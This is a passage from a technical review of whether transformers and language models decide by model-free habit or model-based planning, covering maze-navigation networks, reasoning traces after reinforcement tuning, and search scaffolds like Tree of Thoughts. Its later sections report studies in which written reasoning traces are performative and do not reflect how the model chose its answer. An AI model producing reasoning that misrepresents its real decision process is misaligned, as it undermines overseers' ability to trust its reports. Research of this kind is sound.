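This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict text computes something like a reward-prediction error from its prompt, and that its choices depend on that error. The evidence that Llama learns by a model-free rule is weaker. The simplified game had no rare transitions, so it never produced the trials that distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Demircan and colleagues also didn't fit a model-based learner to the choices. A planner would take later rewards into account too, and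 it would need a signal that an outcome differed from its prediction to correct its model. The correlation of 0.58 corresponds to about a third of the variance, and the researchers obtained it by picking the best match from many features.

Their third task comes closer to a comparison. Llama read a random walk among 15 nodes, with no rewards, and predicted each next node. The researchers compared its features with a table of transition probabilities and with the successor representation, which stores how often an agent in state s can expect to visit each other state s′, counting later visits less. If M(s,s′) is this expected number of visits, the value of a state is

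V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

An agent that chose by these values would pass an outcome devaluation test, because changing one entry in R changes every value that depends on it. It would fail after someone swapped the levers, because M adds up visits along the old routes. An agent can learn M from prediction errors, as it can learn Q.

Llama's features matched the successor representation better than the table (maximum correlations of 0.62 and 0.49). They also matched the successor representation's prediction errors much better than the surprise computed from the table at each step (0.60 and 0.18). Removing the feature that best matched these errors lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent on a walk where several next nodes are always possible. These results concern what Llama predicts, not how it chooses. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that language model agents' actions in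 a navigation task and a web task do not always follow the values the agents represent.

### Dynamics learned from the prompt

A transformer can also learn from its prompt how an environment responds to actions. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, trained transformers on recordings of PPO agents learning many different tasks. Each transformer learned to predict the agent's next action from the history so far. It also learned to predict what any action would lead to, including the next observation, the reward and the total reward still to come.

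An ordinary program then uses these predictions to plan. It takes several candidate actions, has the transformer predict the result of each, and extends the most promising sequences step by step. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, adds the real result to the history and starts again. In one test environment, a 9-by-9 grid, the researchers randomly reassigned what the five actions did, giving 120 versions. The transformer had to infer from the history which action moved up and which moved left, so it could not rely on a fixed set of transitions stored in its weights.

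Planning improved on the model-free versions in all three grid environments, but results varied more on simulated robot-arm tasks. The best planning version raised the success rate from 76 to 87 percent on inserting a peg and from 96 to 100 percent on sweeping. A version built on a different transformer design gained ten percentage points on the peg task and nothing on reaching or pushing.

Transformers that had learned to predict outcomes but chose their actions directly did about as well as the model-free baselines. Training a network to predict the effects of actions therefore brought little benefit until a separate program used those predictions to choose actions. In systems with such a program, the transformer supplies the world model and the program does the planning.

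### Grids and mazes

Fang and Rajan studied what a transformer does without such a program. They trained a three-layer network on tasks in which an agent has explored an unfamiliar place and must then find its way to a reward. The prompt contains one memory token for each step of the exploration, recording the state, the action, the next state and the reward. A final query token gives the agent's current state, and the network outputs an action. Training was supervised, with the best action as the target.

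The researchers trained separate networks on 5-by-5 grids and on tree-shaped mazes. The test mazes had seven levels and 127 states. Each state appeared as a random list of ten numbers, which changed from task to task, so the network couldn't recognize a place from training. It had to work out the layout and the reward's location from the prompt.

In grids, the network often went straight to the reward after encountering it only once. Q-learning agents did worse, even though they replayed the same experience until their values stopped changing. When the exploration had reached the reward by a roundabout path, the network took the shortest route in more than 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for random choices, often crossing squares it had never visited. In mazes, it also did well from states that the agent had visited only after its last reward. Tabular Q-learning does poorly there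 because no recorded path leads from those states to the reward.

Fang and Rajan looked for stored values by training linear decoders, like the probes described earlier, on the query token's activations. A state d steps from the reward has value γ^d. In grids, they decoded this value accurately, but they decoded a version based on straight-line distance even more accurately. The agent can't move diagonally, so this suggests that the network represents locations rather than values. In mazes, the decoded value was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward (an appendix says one or two). The decoder worked best with γ at 0.4, which makes the value 0.16 two steps away and 0.004 six steps away. Some states in the maze are twelve steps from the reward, so these values could not guide the agent through it.

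To look for planning, Fang and Rajan measured how much each memory token influenced the network's choice. Tokens near the agent's current state and near the goal mattered most, and those in between had little or no influence. The researchers then blocked the query token from attending to any memory of a particular state on the route. The network still chose correctly when that state was in the middle. A planner that traced the route when it had to choose would need those middle states, so Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither model-free learning nor model-based planning.

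The researchers propose a different algorithm for each task. In grids, the network uses the recorded steps to work out where each state lies, calculates the direction from the current state to the goal, and picks an action in that direction. The researchers could decode both the position and the direction by the second layer. Blocking that layer's access to memories near the agent or the goal impaired the network's choices, as expected if the layer compares the two positions.

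The maze algorithm relies on the maze being a tree, where the best action is almost always to go back toward the root. Apart from the goal itself, the only exceptions are the six states on the route from the root to the reward, where the agent must turn left or right. The network marks the memory tokens on this route, starting from the reward. At the query, it checks whether any marked token contains the current state. If one does, the network reads the turn from that token. Otherwise, it goes back toward the root.

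Suppose A is the root, with B to the left and C to the right, and the reward is at D, below B. The agent walks from A to B to D, then back through B and A to C. The network can mark the step from D to B because it starts at the reward, and then the step from B to A because it connects to the first marked step. If the query is A, the marked step from B to A includes it, so the agent reverses that step and goes left. If the query is C, no marked step includes it, so the agent goes back up.

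The agent took the first step down, from A to B, before it had found the reward. Tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, so the network can't mark that step, but it can use the return journey if it represents the reverse of each move. Fang and Rajan decoded the reverse moves from the memory tokens. They also found that the last layer chose correctly when it could attend only to marked tokens containing the current state, and did worse when it could attend only to unmarked ones.

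### Planning in advance

One reply to "neither" is that marking the route is planning, done before the network receives the question. The network starts from the reward, links transitions it has read about, and finds the right action for each state along the route. These are steps in a model-based calculation, and the result is new for every maze.

The reply depends on what counts as decision time. Fang and Rajan count only the computation in the query token. Memory tokens can't attend to the query, so the network can process them before it receives the agent's location. But if a program supplies the memories and the query together, the same forward pass joins the route and chooses the action. Joining the route is then part of the computation that makes the decision, by the definition of a forward pass used here.

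The blocking experiment doesn't count against this reply either. It stopped the query token from reading about the middle of the route, but the memory tokens had already exchanged information with one another. The experiment therefore shows that the query token doesn't trace the route, but the network as a whole may have done so. Fang and Rajan's decoding suggests that it has. The marks could be decoded first near the reward and at the far end of the route, and only later in the middle, where the network has to combine more transitions. Blocking attention between memory tokens would be a more direct test.

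For mazes, "planning in advance" seems a better description than "neither", although the network has no alternatives to weigh because each maze is a tree with only one route to the reward. The reply is less convincing for grids, where the network prepares a map in advance but chooses by direction, without predicting the next state or following a chain of transitions. Its shortcuts cross squares it has never visited, so it can't just be joining recorded steps. Heading toward the goal always works in an open grid, but it could lead the agent into a wall if one were in the way. The grid result is Fang and Rajan's best case for a strategy that is neither model-free nor model-based, and a later section discusses what it means for the distinction.

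Fang and Rajan analyzed the best-performing network for each task, though a six-layer version trained on mazes relied on the same parts of its memory. Earlier studies of networks trained to learn in context had inferred model-based planning from behavior, and Fang and Rajan acknowledge that other settings may produce it. A language model has many more layers and is trained very differently, but it also processes its prompt token by token and can store intermediate results in each token's activations. It could therefore also compute a route before it reaches the question.

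Planning in advance can also leave the network with an outdated plan, a problem that planning at the moment of choice avoids. Suppose we add a line to the end of the small maze's prompt to report that the passage between B and D has closed or that D no longer holds a reward. The network can't revise the marks on earlier tokens, because those tokens can't attend to the new line. It would still turn left at A unless the computation at the query token took both the new line and the old marks into account. Fang and Rajan didn't test this, since they kept the reward and the passages fixed within each prompt. Their network might fail such a test only because its training never included changes partway through a prompt, so a fair test would first have to train it on mazes with such changes.

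## Written reasoning after reinforcement tuning

A model that writes text before it answers can avoid the maze network's problem with outdated marks. It can copy an old result into a new token, correct it and continue from the correction. Reinforcement tuning has made such written reasoning common. The text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens.

### What writing adds to a forward pass

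Each layer of a transformer reads the output of the layer below it, at its own position and earlier ones. If a network works out an intermediate result in layer 30, layer 5 can't use that result at any later position. But once the network writes the result as a token, the token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and every layer can build on it. A network with 40 layers that writes 500 tokens can therefore chain up to 20,000 layer-steps instead of 40. Training doesn't seem to make each pass deeper. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that reasoning models use about as much depth per token as the models they came from, and gain from longer contexts instead.

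Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers, first with the problem alone and then with the correct partial sums added after it. Accuracy rose from 5 to 96 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0 to 49 percent for Llama-2-7b. The researchers supplied the partial sums, so the experiment shows how much a model gains from having correct intermediate results in its context, but not whether it would write them itself.

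### A search in sentences

Suppose a model has to plan a delivery round. It is 9:00, and a van must reach a bakery by 10:00 and a school by 11:00. The bakery is 50 minutes from the depot, the school is 30 minutes from the depot, and the drive between them takes 40 minutes. The model might write:

| Sentence in the trace | Role |
|---|---|
| The school is closer, so try going there first. | Proposal |
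| The van would reach the school at 9:30 and the bakery at 10:10. | Prediction |
| That is ten minutes late for the bakery. | Evaluation |
| Go back to the depot and try the bakery first. | Backtracking and a new proposal |
| The van would reach the bakery at 9:50 and the school at 10:30. | Prediction |
| Both are on time, so start with the bakery. | Evaluation and choice |

If the last sentence depends on the earlier ones, this is planning, even though no single pass has to do more than add minutes or compare two times. If the bakery moved its deadline to 10:15, the same procedure would accept the first route without any change to the weights.

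But nothing in the trace works out whether to backtrack. The model assigns a high probability to "Go back" after "ten minutes late", perhaps because tuning rewarded responses that backtracked. It also doesn't weigh up whether another check would be worth the effort. The model can therefore carry out a search in the trace while branching and stopping out of learned habit.

### The learned decision to deliberate

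Hanna and Corrado studied when model-free training would produce such reflexes. They extended the Markov decision process with thought actions, which change the agent's internal "thought state" τ but earn no reward and don't affect the world. An optimal policy never takes a thought action, since it could choose the right ordinary action immediately and avoid the delay. Thinking helps only an agent whose immediate choices are worse than the ones it would make after thinking. When training improves the policy, it selects a thought that leads to state τ′ if

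γ V(s,τ′) > Q(s,τ,a) for every ordinary action a

Suppose a model is right half the time if it answers at once and 80 percent of the time if it reasons first, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99 per token. Twenty tokens of reasoning reduce the value of the answer to 0.8 × 0.82, or 0.65, which is still above 0.5. Sixty tokens reduce it to 0.44, so the model should answer immediately. The training algorithm can compare the rewards that followed reasoning with those that didn't, so it doesn't have to predict what the reasoning will contain. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the delay doesn't reduce the answer's value unless the developers penalize or limit length.

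A thought can also be useful without predicting anything. Hanna and Corrado trained a transformer to imitate an agent that output the symbol A before heading for one corner of a grid and B before heading for the opposite corner. They then rewarded the transformer for visiting both corners in order. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second, and it learned the task much faster than a copy that couldn't output the symbols. Each symbol only triggers a stored routine. A language model's "let me check this carefully" could work the same way, by creating a context in which careful solutions usually follow.

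All this partly supports the view that written reasoning is habitual deliberation. Hu and colleagues also report evidence that the length of a trace often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than on how much computation it needs. In another study they describe, models wrote less once problems became hard enough, even with plenty of tokens left. This is weaker evidence of habit, since giving up on a hopeless problem can be sensible.

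The opposing view is that a fixed control rule can't make the whole process habitual, because every planner has such a rule and would then count as habitual too. Depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, always backtracks at a dead end. Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used, has no natural stopping point, so programmers usually let it run for as long as the application allows, as Hanna and Corrado point out. Requiring an agent to plan whether to plan wouldn't remove the need for a fixed rule, because something would still have to decide when that planning should end.

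The two views are compatible because they concern different actions. Changing the bakery's deadline tests how the model chooses a route. An experimenter could test how it chooses to deliberate by announcing that the van waits five minutes for every sentence the model writes. If the model still wrote all six sentences, the van would be late for the bakery. "Habitual deliberation" would then accurately describe the model's choice to reason, even though it chose the route by comparing outcomes.

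### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Tuning might teach a model the steps of a search, or only when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by reconstructing what training had added. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Four of the reasoning models had learned to reason through reinforcement tuning alone, and four through distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's traces. The ninth had learned from written demonstrations and then from reinforcement.

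The researchers first trained a small sparse autoencoder on each reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence, to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they then found a vector that pushed the base model towards producing that step. In the hybrid of the two models, the base model writes the text. When the two models favor different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add before the base model continues.

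The table gives percentages for two reasoning models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base. GSM8K contains school math problems, and MATH500 contains harder ones.

| Training of the reasoning model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement tuning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94 |
| Reinforcement tuning | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
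| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32 |
| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |

Across all sizes and three tests, the hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement alone and 11 percent for distilled ones. In the reinforcement-trained pairs, the researchers steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. Picking the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent in the two pairs they tested. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new steps.

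This is good evidence that base models can produce many of the right steps, but in the hybrid the finished reasoning model runs beside the base model throughout, and the vectors were fitted to the reasoning model's tokens. Knowing when to take a step may also be the hardest part of a search. To backtrack at the right moment, a system has to detect that its current line of reasoning has failed, and in the hybrid the reasoning model may be doing this evaluation. The two larger reinforcement-trained pairs also recovered only 49 to 60 percent of the gap on the two harder tests, so much of what tuning added there remains unexplained. Venhoff and colleagues concede that the low figures for distilled models could partly reflect the limits of their method for finding vectors.

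### Sharpening or new ability

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement tuning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model succeeds on 30 percent of attempts at one problem and 2 percent at another. After tuning, it succeeds 90 percent of the time on the first and never on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 16 to 45 percent, but its average chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) falls from 96 to 50 percent because it no longer solves the second problem.

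Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that tuned models did better with few attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts (k) increased. On one math test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its tuned version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's traces for 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

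Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the tuned model's responses were to the base model, using only two problems, and found that they resembled the base model's most likely responses. A distilled model, by contrast, outperformed its base model at every k they tested. They conclude that current reinforcement methods make existing solutions more likely without adding new ways of reasoning, although they leave open whether much more training would change this.

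Later results on familiar tasks agree with the earlier ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school math problems that a model got right only after tuning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), tuning Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), whose experiments control what the model has already learned. They pretrained small models on invented math problems that took 2 to 10 operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement tuning raised pass@1 on problems of these lengths, but never pass@128. Tuning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model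 could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 at those lengths and also at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost never succeeded.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows why a model's ability before reinforcement tuning matters. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying the first and then the second turns 52814 into 28145 and then 58145. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but solved none of the 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. GRPO then had no effect on two of the models. The third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48 percent on a single attempt. It had solved six of 2,000 training problems before tuning, which gave GRPO some correct answers to reinforce.

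A hundred worked examples of combined operations were enough to help the other two. With these examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18 percent of the test problems within 64 attempts, and GRPO then raised this to 48 percent. Similarly, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a little guidance from a teacher to make some unsolved problems solvable, and improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement tuning.

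These results are compatible with Yue and colleagues' if tuning mostly makes a model more reliable on familiar problems, but can also let it solve problems it previously couldn't when it knows the parts and sometimes combines them correctly. The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Suppose a solution takes four choices, and the base model makes each one correctly a tenth of the time. It finds the whole solution once in 10,000 attempts on average, so 128 attempts would probably all fail. If tuning raises each probability to 0.9, the model succeeds 66 percent of the time. Tuning has only made the model more likely to make choices it could already make, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. Raising the probability of one complete solution would look more like strengthening a habit, whereas better choices at each step could also help on new problems.

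### How systematic the search is

Some researchers have taught models to search by having them imitate transcripts. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), *Stream of Search* (2024) trained a model on the steps of depth-first and breadth-first searches written out as text. Later projects turned the output of other planners into traces, including traces that recover from mistakes. *Search, Fail, Recover* also notes that the benefits of backtracking depend strongly on the task. A model trained on transcripts can copy its control rule from a search program, but one that learns its rule from rewards for correct answers isn't guaranteed to cover the options.

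Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, define a systematic search as one that follows the rules of the problem, reaches a solution, and visits only states that help to find a solution or rule out an alternative. They found many violations in reasoning models, including skipped branches, returns to the wrong earlier state and repeated attempts. In a puzzle that asks for 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept retrying a sum that gave 19 before finding 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens.

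They also calculate why such faults could go unnoticed on easy problems. If a search keeps the branch leading to a given solution with probability q at each decision, its chance of finding at least one of m solutions at depth d is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With ten solutions and a q of 0.9, the formula gives almost 100 percent at depth 5, 77 percent at depth 20 and 15 percent at depth 40. It treats the solutions as independent, which they wouldn't be if they shared branches, but it shows how a model could do well on short problems and then fail abruptly on longer ones.

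The shape of a reasoning trace partly predicts whether its answer is right. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, converted traces into trees and trained a classifier to predict correctness from them. For one model, the classifier was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a classifier that used only length. Too much branching was one sign of a wrong answer.

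In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied Go problems in which the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. They sorted the steps in each trace into exploring a move, reading out what follows, evaluating the position and backtracking, much like the roles in the delivery example. Better models found the right move earlier and spent more of their effort on it. Without a list of candidate moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 65 percent of the easy problems and 19 percent of the hard ones. KataGo, a Go engine whose neural network guides its search, solved 49 percent of the easy problems and just over 40 percent of the hard ones. An unguided search solved 5 percent and 1 percent.

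Bai and colleagues conclude that most models search more like the unguided program than like KataGo. They base this on a measure of search efficiency that is higher when a model spends more effort on the correct move, so it will tend to rise and fall with accuracy, whatever causes the model's failures. Many failed traces also contained other problems, such as losing track of the stones. For Gemini, the researchers could analyze only summaries of the reasoning.

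A trace can also contain a deep search that the model doesn't use. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They extracted search trees from 9,696 traces by 14 models and compared several rules for predicting the chosen move. One rule scored the positions at the ends of the tree and worked backwards, assuming each player would choose their best move. A "myopic" rule scored only the position immediately after the model's own move. The myopic rule predicted moves better for every model they fitted. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

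The written trees may omit the opponent's best reply, which would make the backward calculation a poor guide even for a player who used it. But Chen and colleagues also deleted selected paragraphs from the traces, and the results again indicated that the models' moves depended mainly on the shallow parts. The models' deepest lines averaged 1.8 moves ahead, against estimates of 4 to 6 for people, though the human figures are inferred by fitting a model to people's moves. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no clear difference. Comparing moves by the positions they immediately produce is still model-based choice, but it is much shallower than the search written in the traces.

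### Whether the written steps cause the answer

If a model's answer is already fixed before it writes out a search, the written search doesn't determine the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Changing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

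This is strong evidence that an early internal preference can shape both the reasoning trace and the action. It doesn't show that the text never affects the decision, since the intervention often failed to reverse the decision, and whether to call a tool may be obvious from the prompt. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on questions that mainly require recall, probes could identify the final answer from the start, long before the text indicated it. This happened much less on harder tasks, where models had more to work out.

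A model's written reasoning can contradict its internal answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a physics question on which Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 written steps. Its written calculation arrived at 0.5 meters per second instead of the correct 1.58, so the trace was not an accurate record of how the model chose its answer.

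An experimenter could edit a predicted arrival time in the delivery plan, as in the proposed mail-server test. If the model still made the same choice, it might have ignored the prediction, or it might have noticed the false time and recalculated it. To tell which, the experimenter would also have to check whether the model corrected the time in its later text.

Even when the reasoning produces the answer, the model may keep writing after settling on it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated the probability of the final answer after each step. On the tasks they tested, the model typically moved between temporary guesses and then settled on a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ended. Later steps did not change its probability. Stopping once the answer was stable shortened traces by up to 55 percent with negligible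 loss of accuracy. The extra steps may be checks that would occasionally catch an error.

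## Search programs built around a language model

A model that writes out a search has to propose the steps, check them and decide when to stop, all in one stream of text. A search program gives some of these jobs to ordinary code, which records the options, calls the model to extend or rate them, and selects which to pursue. The roles of policy, world model, value function and planner are easiest to identify in these systems because each has its own prompt or code.

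### Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known of these programs in *Tree of Thoughts*. They cite the contrast between model-free learning and model-based planning, and suggest that a language model's token-by-token choices resemble fast, automatic thought and might benefit from a deliberate planner. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once.

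With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution takes three steps:

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Rating of the numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Can reach 24 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | Can reach 24 |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved |

The language model writes everything in this table, but in different roles. When prompted for possible next steps, the model acts as a policy. When it writes that 4, 4 and 10 remain, it acts as a world model, because it is predicting the result of a step. In response to a separate prompt, it rates whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, and this rating ("sure", "likely" or "impossible") serves as a value function. The code acts as the planner. It collects the proposals, requests several ratings of each, keeps the five best positions and has the model extend them.

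The model might also propose 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. No combination of these makes 24, so an accurate rating would lead the code to drop that branch. The model might instead start with 10 − 4 = 6 and then subtract 9 from 13, which again leaves 4 and 6. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, notes that such programs usually store the whole sequence of steps as the state, so they can search the same position twice unless they recover the remaining numbers from the text.

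The rating step includes a small search. In a version of the rating prompt in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024), one example shows three ways of combining 4, 4 and 10, which give 18, 36 and 24, followed by the rating "confident". Another shows failed attempts to make 24 from 5, 7 and 8, but the rating is still "likely" because the numbers are in a reasonable range. The value function therefore mixes calculation with a rough guess. The first step in the table also leads to the position 4, 4, 10, so with this prompt the model could copy the rating from the example.

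GPT-4 solved 4 percent of the puzzles with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 74 percent with Tree of Thoughts. Extra attempts do not explain the whole gain, since GPT-4 found at least one correct answer for only 49 percent of the puzzles when given 100 ordinary attempts at each. About 60 percent of the ordinary attempts had already failed after the first step. Tree of Thoughts' success rate fell to 45 percent when the code kept only the best position at each step.

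These results show that a search program can make much better use of a model's proposals, but an ordinary program could solve the Game of 24 without a language model. Each step combines two of the remaining numbers in at most six ways, so there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences to try. The model's contribution matters more in problems with too many options to list. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* found that larger models help mainly by generating better steps rather than by judging them better.

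Tree of Thoughts can also pass a form of outcome devaluation test. Suppose the programmer changes the target in the rating prompt from 24 to 10. Once the search reaches 4 and 6, it should choose 4 + 6 instead of 4 × 6, with no change to the model's weights. This depends on the model rating positions by the new target. If it rated them by their resemblance to familiar solutions for 24, its ratings would mislead the planner.

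### Which roles the language model fills

Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which Shibo Hao and colleagues also published in 2023, makes the world model more explicit. The language model proposes actions and predicts the state that each would produce, such as the arrangement of blocks after one move. Monte Carlo tree search then selects which sequence to extend. As in Tree of Thoughts, the same model reasons and simulates, but RAP predicts each state in a separate step instead of alongside the proposed action.

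WebDreamer, by Yu Gu and colleagues, applies this idea to websites. Unlike a step in an arithmetic puzzle, an action on a website, such as a purchase, may be impossible to undo. WebDreamer therefore has the language model describe how the page would change after each candidate action, rates the imagined results, and carries out the most promising action.

This works only if the imagined pages are accurate enough. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of another web agent trained a separate world model because they found that off-the-shelf language models could not accurately simulate the results of web actions. Errors also accumulate with depth. If each predicted page has a 60 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, three consecutive predictions are all correct only 22 percent of the time.

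In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a smaller role for the language model. The model suggests a plan, and external checkers, such as a program that simulates the plan's steps, either accept it or return a list of faults, after which the model tries again. A plan that passes is valid by the checkers' standards however the model produced it, so the model could work entirely by habit. But someone has to supply the checkers, and the method fails if the model never suggests a valid plan.

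### Simulators written as code

A language model can also write the simulator before the agent acts, and a conventional planner then chooses the actions. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, Pinductor. It handles tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, which are usually modelled as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs).

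The language model receives a description of the task, the names of its objects and actions, and ten recorded episodes. It writes code for the likely starting states, the effect of each action, what the agent will see, and the rewards. To test this code, another program samples many possible hidden states, applies the recorded actions to each, and compares the predicted views with the real ones. It weights each state by exp(−d/κ), where d is the distance between the two views and κ sets how much error to tolerate. If κ is 0.5, two states with distances of 0 and 1 have weights of 1 and 0.135, which normalize to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The program reports the largest errors to the language model, which revises its code.

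During an episode, the planner uses the finished simulator to choose actions. It works like A*, a classical search algorithm that combines the length of the path so far with an estimate of the length remaining. The language model doesn't choose any of the actions. If an outcome loses its value, a programmer can change the line of code that rewards it, and the planner will use the new value for its next choice.

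Pinductor won 83 percent of episodes in Lava, a grid with deadly squares, and 80 percent in Four Rooms. When the language model wrote the simulator in a single attempt, the win rates were only 8 and 5 percent. When the language model received the same demonstrations but chose actions directly from a partial view, its rewards were close to zero in both tasks. The model therefore contained a good deal of information about how these environments work that it didn't turn into good actions when choosing them directly. After three episodes of practice, Pinductor did about as well overall as DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, did after a thousand.

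Some of the failures came from the planner rather than the world model. On the medium and hard levels of Minesweeper, the same planner failed even with the true rules, because winning takes 30 or 54 safe clicks in a row. In a block-moving task, by contrast, Six and colleagues traced the main error to one rule about what the gripper does at the end of a row, which the recorded episodes did not determine. The language model was also unreliable. Given the same request fifty times, it wrote an exactly correct simulator for the block task 36 percent of the time.

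The table compares the roles in these designs.

| Design | Proposes actions | Predicts results | Rates results | Controls the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | Language model | Language model | Language model | Breadth-first search code |
| RAP | Language model | Language model | Language model | Monte Carlo tree search |
| WebDreamer | Language model | Language model | Language model | Code that picks the best-rated action |
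| Kambhampati and colleagues' proposal | Language model | External checkers | External checkers | Loop that requests another plan |
| Pinductor | Planner | Code the language model wrote | Code the language model wrote | A*-style planner |

### Later systems

Some later systems dropped the external program. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) has the model write the search for the Game of 24 within one response, which uses fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts. Reasoning models now write such searches without a special prompt. But researchers still build on the earlier design. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) is a general system for running chains, trees and graphs of model calls, and its examples include a new version of Tree of Thoughts for the Game of 24.

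Sharon argues that these programs neglect decades of work on classical search, including ways to prune branches and estimate the distance to the goal. Language models also create problems that classical search programs don't have. A model can propose different steps each time it is given the same position, and five options listed in one response are often less varied than five sampled separately.

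A scaffold can run an agent without searching. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", its term for a scaffold, and the definition doesn't require the harness to compare possible actions.

Explicit search also remains useful for choosing among programs instead of actions. Pinductor searches for a world model before it searches for actions. It keeps a tree of simulator versions and uses a rule called UCB1 to pick which one the language model should revise next, balancing versions that scored well against versions it has rarely tried. Each version is scored by how well it fits recorded episodes.

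### Offering agents a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models a simulator and let them decide how to use it. The models worked on four kinds of agent task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions had none of a learned model's errors. An agent could try up to three actions in the copy and see pictures of the result before it acted.

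The researchers ran each task without the simulator, with it as an option, and with an instruction to simulate before every real action. The figures below are percentages. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the agent used the optional simulator at least once.

| Model | Success, no simulator | Success, optional | Success, required | Episodes with optional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
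| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 20.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | 99.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22.1 |

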